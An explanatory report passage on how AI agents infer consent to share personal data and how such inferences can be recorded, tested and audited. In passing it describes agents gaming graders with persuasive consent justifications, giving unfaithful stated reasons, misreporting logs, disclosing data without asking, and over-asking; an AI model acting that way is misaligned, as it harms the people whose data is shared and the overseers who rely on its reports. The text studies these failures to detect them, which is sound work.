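If missing something useful is nine times as bad as fetching something useless, an agent should fetch anything with more than a 10 per cent chance of being useful. The formula describes the pattern in the results but doesn't prove that models work this way internally.

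*Privacy Collapse* (2026) warns that a model fine-tuned to be helpful may include remembered details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. *BenchPreS* found that the models that followed users' remembered preferences most closely also applied them more often in the wrong settings.

Asking an agent to justify its actions may not fix this if the justification earns points too, because the agent could learn to write persuasive arguments that Ana must have agreed. It would be safer to check the claim of consent against the evidence, using a grader that doesn't know whether the task succeeded. Cao's team did something similar in reverse, removing the unauthorised steps from the record before judging whether the agent had finished. A task should also count as handled well when the agent asks the right person and waits, even if the answer is no.

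### When questions are free

Heavy penalties for mistakes can make an agent ask about everything. If training doesn't penalize questions, *c* is zero in the earlier threshold of 1 − *c*/*h*, so the agent never has a reason to act without asking.

GPT-5.4 came close to this when running PrivacyFlow, consulting the simulated user in 89.4 per cent of tasks. When Staab's team counted every approved consultation as a success for privacy, the share of sequences that passed rose from 70 to 98 per cent. But the simulated user approved most requests with little resistance, so the higher figure partly measures how readily that user agrees. Training an agent with such a user would teach it to expect approval whenever it asks.

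Training could instead use simulated people who sometimes refuse, misread a question or get tired of answering. Each question should carry a small penalty, and a question to the wrong person should receive no reward. Decisions that need actual consent, such as cloning a stranger's voice, should stay outside this trade-off.

### When the majority decides for everyone

Suppose 100 people with diabetes consider a use of their posts, and 80 would allow it. If developers keep only the majority's answer as the training label, a perfectly trained agent will go ahead in all 100 cases, including the 20 where the person objects. Many of those 20 people may object again next time, because they share a religion, an employer or an experience that makes exposure more dangerous for them.

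This much disagreement is realistic. In PrivacyAlign, two people judging the same message agreed 78 per cent of the time about whether it leaked something. Some of the disagreement came from carelessness, but Tamber and colleagues warn that a single reward can hide legitimate differences in people's norms. Their 599 participants had degrees and spoke fluent English, and probably included no one from a community as small as the Havasupai, whose objections to research on their origins most outsiders would not have predicted.

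CIMemories drops every case in which its three simulated people disagree. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it also removes the cases in which an agent most needs to notice that people disagree.

Developers could keep the full distribution of people's answers and train the agent to ask when a sizeable minority would object and the harm would be serious. The person's own decisions should outweigh other people's answers. If those decisions don't settle the matter, the agent can hand the decision back to the person, as ARIEL does.

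## How can an agent's inferences about consent be audited?

Even a well-trained agent will sometimes wrongly infer that someone agreed, and that person may never find out. An auditor can look for these mistakes afterwards, but only if the agent recorded what it relied on to infer consent. Ordinary software logs aren't enough, because they show only what a program did and when.

### What a record should contain

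For each decision, the auditor needs the evidence, its date and source, the scope the agent assumed, the new use, and the agent's reason for not asking the person. Here is how Ana's agent might record giving her phone number to the second restaurant, with invented dates and figures.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Sent Ana's phone number to the second restaurant to confirm a table, 20 November 2026, 18:04 |
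| Affected person | Ana, who is also the user |
| Evidence | (a) Ana let the agent give her number to the first restaurant. (b) She asked for a table at the second |
| Date and source | (a) 9 October 2026, permission screen, copy saved. (b) 20 November 2026, message to the agent |
| Scope assumed | (a) One booking, now over. (b) Booking the table; she did not mention her number |
| New use | Same number and purpose, different restaurant, no marketing |
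| Consent | None to this disclosure. The agent expected her to agree |
| Reason for not asking | About a 90% chance that she would agree, above the 67% needed when the likely harm is an unwanted call. She had not told the agent to ask next time |
| Follow-up | Told her at 18:05 and asked whether to do the same for other restaurants |
| Agent | Model version, tools and settings in use |

If the agent had written only "Ana agreed on 9 October", it would have cited a real event, but she agreed to a different disclosure then. Listing what she had agreed to next to the new use makes the difference easy to see. It also lets an auditor disagree with the agent, perhaps because Ana gets a lot of nuisance calls and would mind another one more than the agent assumed.

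The agent should record its reasons for inferring consent before it acts, since afterwards it could change them to fit the result. Ordinary software should log the times, the recipient and the exact data sent, because a model can misreport them.

An agent sometimes makes an inference about consent without identifying it as one. In the keyboard sale, Robb's address may have been in a reply template, so Muse's model may never have assessed whether he had agreed to disclose it. An auditor should therefore start with everything the agent sent and check that each disclosure has a record, instead of reading only the decisions the agent marked as inferences.

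When several agents share a task, an auditor needs more than one agent's records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses the term "decision–action lineage" for an auditable chain from the source data to an action and its effects, with an entry for every handoff between agents. Such a chain would connect the agent that collected Ana's posts to the one that set her insurance premium.

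### Existing formats

Organisations already have a specification for recording consent, TS 27560. ISO/IEC's *Privacy technologies* (2023) describes a consent record, which the organisation keeps, and a consent receipt, which it gives to the person for her own files. Pandit, Lindquist and Krog (2024) explain in *Implementing ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 Consent Records and Receipts for GDPR and DGA* that a record has four parts:

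- a header that identifies the record
- details of the processing, such as its purpose, the data and how long the organisation will keep it
- the parties involved
- events, such as giving or withdrawing consent, with the time, the method and who did it.

The vocabulary Pandit and colleagues use to fill in these fields can also record that someone acted on another person's behalf. For the pre-ticked marketing box on the second restaurant's website, the record could then have named Ana's agent instead of Ana.

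But Pandit and colleagues warn that a record can't establish by itself that consent was valid, and it doesn't have to reproduce what the person saw. Consent obtained through a manipulative banner could therefore look valid in the record unless the organisation also saved the screen. The paper lists no field for explaining why an old permission should cover a new use. Receipts can contain even less, since the specification requires only an identifier and a version number. ISO/IEC had a revision under way in July 2026, which would be a good opportunity to add the missing fields.

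Kadaboina (2026), in *Anumati*, proposes records for agents that use other agents' services and accept their terms. Kadaboina had earlier built a system that stored exactly which version of a company's terms each customer had accepted. The median customer spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen, so the records proved acceptance but not understanding or compliance. Anumati, named after the Sanskrit word for consent, uses three kinds of record:

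1. The service publishes its policy as separate clauses, with a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text.
2. The agent that wants to use the service records whether it understands and accepts each clause. It can't skip any.
3. Before each action, that agent cites the relevant clause, decides whether to go ahead, stop or escalate, and writes down its reason.

In a demonstration, a marketing agent accepted the terms of a data-analysis agent. It then blocked its own request to combine data for behavioural profiling, which the terms prohibited, and went ahead with a statistical analysis. Keeping records of such decisions needs little computing power. On a laptop, checking the structure of a trail of 1,000 entries took about a quarter of a millisecond.

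Anumati covers an agent's agreement to another agent's terms, so two agents could keep a perfect audit trail while exchanging Ana's data without anyone asking her. Its third record is still a useful template, because if Ana's permissions replaced the policy clauses, her agent would have to cite a specific permission each time it acted. Anumati also requires an agent to renew its acceptance when its model or settings change, because a new model may interpret a clause differently, and the same risk applies to Ana's instructions.

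Apeiron, Dell’Anna and colleagues (2025), in *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*, define consent formally enough for software to check. They write a consent as

⟨*G*, *R*, *N*, *g*, *t*⟩

where *G* gives consent, *R* receives it, *N* is the set of rules they have agreed, *g* is the goal that *R* has stated and *t* is the action. If any of these changes, it is a different consent. Each consent is also in one of seven states. It starts as "negotiating" and becomes "active" if the parties agree or "deferred" if they don't. An active consent can then end as "honoured", "violated", "unrealised" (it expired before anyone used it) or "renegotiate" (someone withdrew).

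Their example is Facebook's Tag Suggestions, which scanned photographs to suggest who was in them. Even if a user authorises that scan, Facebook would need separate authorisation to store biometric data from it, because storing the data is a separate action, even though the photograph and the company are the same.

Under this model, Ana's permission for the first restaurant doesn't cover the second. The agent would have to ask her, because the model doesn't allow agents to act on predictions. That is stricter than the record above, but the model is still useful for sorting an agent's actions, since any action that affects someone else's data or property and matches no active consent needs some other justification. The model gives every resource a single owner, so it would be hard to apply to a photograph of four friends. Apeiron and colleagues have not yet tested it in a working system or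 with users.

### Who has to prove consent

Under the GDPR, an organisation that relies on consent must be able to demonstrate that the person gave it. So if Ana complained about the marketing company's offers, she wouldn't have to prove that she had never agreed to them, which would be hard to do.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-61/19* (2020) applied this rule to Orange România, a mobile phone company. Its contracts contained a clause stating that customers had agreed to let the company keep copies of their identity documents. The Romanian data protection authority fined the company because it had ticked the box beside the clause before customers signed. The court held that a contract like this could not demonstrate valid consent. Orange România had also required customers to put any refusal in writing. The court objected to this too, because the company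 was responsible for showing that customers had actively agreed.

The marketing company's entry "consent given" has the same weakness as Orange România's ticked box, because it doesn't show what Ana did. Proof would have to include what she saw and how she responded. Evidence that the website normally asks people properly would not be enough.

Auditors should apply the same rule outside Europe and treat a missing record as no consent. The organisation benefits from the use and controls the evidence, while Ana may not know there is anything to dispute.

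In Europe, companies may soon rely on consent less often. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a negotiating position on the data protection part of the Digital Omnibus. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the position keeps the Commission's plan to let companies rely on legitimate interest for AI. The plan is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. A company that relied on legitimate interest would not have to prove consent, but it would have to justify using the data in another way. Its agents' records should show which ground it relied on at the time, so that it can't switch to legitimate interest after failing to prove consent.

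### Changing one fact at a time

Records show what an agent decided, but an auditor also needs to know whether the agent would notice a difference that affects consent. The paired cases proposed for training can also test this if the auditor writes new ones that the developer has not seen.

For example, if the restaurant's marketing partner wants Ana's number, the agent should ask her first, but a change from Greek to Thai food should not affect whether it asks. Reacting to irrelevant changes and failing to react to relevant ones need separate scores, because an agent that asks about everything would never make the first error but would always make the second.

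Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the auditor also has to rerun the original case. Suppose the decision changes in 6 of 100 reruns, and in 8 of 100 runs where the auditor changes the food to Thai. The difference could easily be chance. If the decision changed in 30 of the 100 runs with Thai food, the agent would be reacting to a detail that has nothing to do with consent.

The test depends on people agreeing beforehand about which facts matter. They would probably agree about the marketing partner, but they might disagree about whether a five-year-old permission is too old. The auditor should report the disputed pairs separately and not mark the agent right or wrong on them.

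### Checking the stated reason

An agent can make the right decision and still give a false account of why. Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed this with older models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then became more likely to choose A on a new question, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible arguments for the answer.

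An auditor can test a stated reason by removing the evidence it refers to. Ana's agent cited her permission of 9 October, so the auditor deletes that permission from a copy of the agent's memory and runs the case again several times. If the agent now asks Ana before sharing her number, the permission probably mattered. If it still shares the number every time, her request for a table may have been enough by itself, and the auditor has to find out whether the agent would share the number for any task.

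The auditor can also add something that should not affect the decision, such as a note that the restaurant pays the agent's developer a commission. If the agent then shares Ana's number more often but still gives her earlier permission as the reason, its records omit part of the explanation.

Both checks need the model and settings used for the original decision, so the record lists them. The checks can show what the agent's decisions generally depend on, but not exactly what happened on 20 November. Tracing a particular decision is easier with a rule-based system like ARIEL.

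Kadaboina accepts that the agent supplies the reasons in Anumati, and that a dishonest agent could record that it understood a prohibition and then break it, but argues that such a record would at least be clearer evidence of bad faith than no record. That may help in a legal dispute, but an auditor who wants to know how the agent decides still has to run the tests.

### Asking people afterwards

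An auditor can randomly sample actions that the agent took on inferred consent and ask the people affected whether they object. The share who object is the objection rate, which the previous two tests don't measure.

Auditors have to word the question neutrally. "We shared your number to secure your table. Was that all right?" encourages people to say yes. A better wording is "Your agent gave your phone number to this restaurant without asking you. Do you object?" Auditors could then ask whether the person would have refused or only wanted to be asked first.

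Suppose 300 people answer and 12 object. The objection rate in the sample is 4 per cent, but another sample would probably give a slightly different figure. Wilson's formula, a standard method for small percentages, gives a 95 per cent interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 0.04, *n* is 300 and *z* is 1.96, the standard value for 95 per cent confidence. The result is (0.0464 ± 0.0231)/1.0128, or about 2.3 to 6.9 per cent. If the agent takes 100,000 such actions a year, people might object to between 2,300 and 6,900 of them.

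If all 300 people in the sample answer without objecting, the true objection rate could still be about 1 per cent. At that rate, the chance of seeing no objections is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. A 1 per cent rate may be acceptable for giving phone numbers to restaurants, but it would be alarming for sending strangers to people's homes.

The calculation assumes the answers are independent, so the auditor should include only one action per person. Otherwise one annoyed user could supply most of the objections. Serious actions need a separate sample, because they are rare and a general sample might contain none. If there are only a few dozen, the auditor should check them all.

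A low objection rate doesn't show that inferred consent was actual consent. People may stay silent because the booking went well or because complaining after the fact seems pointless.

### People who don't answer or can't be reached

The calculation also depends on the people who reply being typical. Suppose the auditor had to contact 500 people to get those 300 answers. The true rate among the 500 could be anywhere from 2.4 per cent, if none of the 200 who didn't reply objects, to 42.4 per cent, if they all do. Both extremes are unlikely, but a larger sample with the same response rate would not narrow the range.

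It is more useful to follow up with some of the people who didn't reply. The auditor could telephone a random 50 of the 200, perhaps offering to pay them for their time. If all 50 answer and five object, about 20 of the 200 probably would, and the estimate for the whole group rises to 32 in 500, or 6.4 per cent. The auditor should not count silence as approval, for the same reason an agent shouldn't.

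People other than the user are harder to include in an audit, but leaving them out can make an agent look much better than it is. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions on inferred consent, of which 9,000 concern users' own information and 1,000 concern someone else's. If 2 per cent of users and 30 per cent of the others would object, the overall rate is 4.8 per cent. Auditors who asked only users would find a rate of 2 per cent and miss the group with the most objections. They need to sample the two groups separately and report a result for each.

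Contacting the people whose consent an agent inferred can cause further harm. If the auditor asks the user's colleague about an email that mentioned his biopsy, the question should go only to him and should not reveal what else the agent was doing for the user. The auditor may have no address for strangers in a photograph, and identifying them by their faces would be worse than leaving them out. It should report how many people it could not reach. It could also ask volunteers about similar cases, but it should exclude their answers from the objection rate because they are hypothetical.

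### The privacy cost of keeping records

A full log of Ana's agent could reveal more about her than many of the disclosures it is meant to check. It would show where she eats, whom she writes to and what she prefers to hide. Even an entry such as "left out diabetes" reveals that she has diabetes.

TS 27560 recommends keeping sensitive information out of records where possible, and otherwise masking it or replacing names with codes. Pandit and colleagues note that this has to be balanced against telling people what they agreed to. Ana's agent could refer to her message by its date and location instead of copying it. It could also store a digital fingerprint of the message to show that nobody has changed it. But a fingerprint is poor protection for something as short as a phone number, because a computer can try every possible number until one matches.

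Deleting evidence protects Ana but makes the audit harder, because once she deletes the message, an auditor can't recover what it said from the fingerprint. One compromise is to keep routine records for a few months, long enough to draw a sample and hear from the people in it, and then delete them. Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to prove consent for as long as it relies on it, so a standing permission needs a longer record than a single booking. Nobody should use the log to train models or choose advertisements, since that would be another new use.

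### Who could do the audit

Ana is the obvious first person to audit her own agent, because she can recognise a wrong assumption about her more easily than anyone else. She could read a monthly list of what the agent shared without asking in a few minutes. Under the GDPR she can also request the personal data a company holds about her, and Pandit and colleagues argue that this includes records of her consent decisions. But she can't check what other people's agents do with her information, or compare her experience with that of thousands of other users.

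A company can run the paired cases and the tracing tests itself, since it has the models and the logs. But an outsider should choose which actions to sample and contact the people involved, because the company could leave out embarrassing actions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company has begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

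Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, including customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

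An auditor could check consent and still follow the redaction rule by publishing objection rates and error counts without naming customers. But METR's job is to assess the risks of Anthropic's models and its safety practices. Checking whether an agent had permission to share someone's phone number is different work that would require access to users' records as well as the company's. Those users would have to be told, and some would reasonably refuse access.

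Critics also doubt that evaluators like METR are independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published the details. The lack of a veto answers part of the criticism, but not the point about authority, since METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

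In Europe, data protection authorities can order a company to hand over information, inspect its premises and fine it, as the Romanian authority fined Orange România. Because they don't need an invitation, they are better placed than an invited evaluator to investigate a company that would rather not know its objection rate. But they can't inspect every agent, so they will depend on complaints, and people rarely complain about a disclosure they never heard of. Requiring companies to publish objection rates, with separate figures for users and for everyone else, would help authorities decide which companies to investigate.
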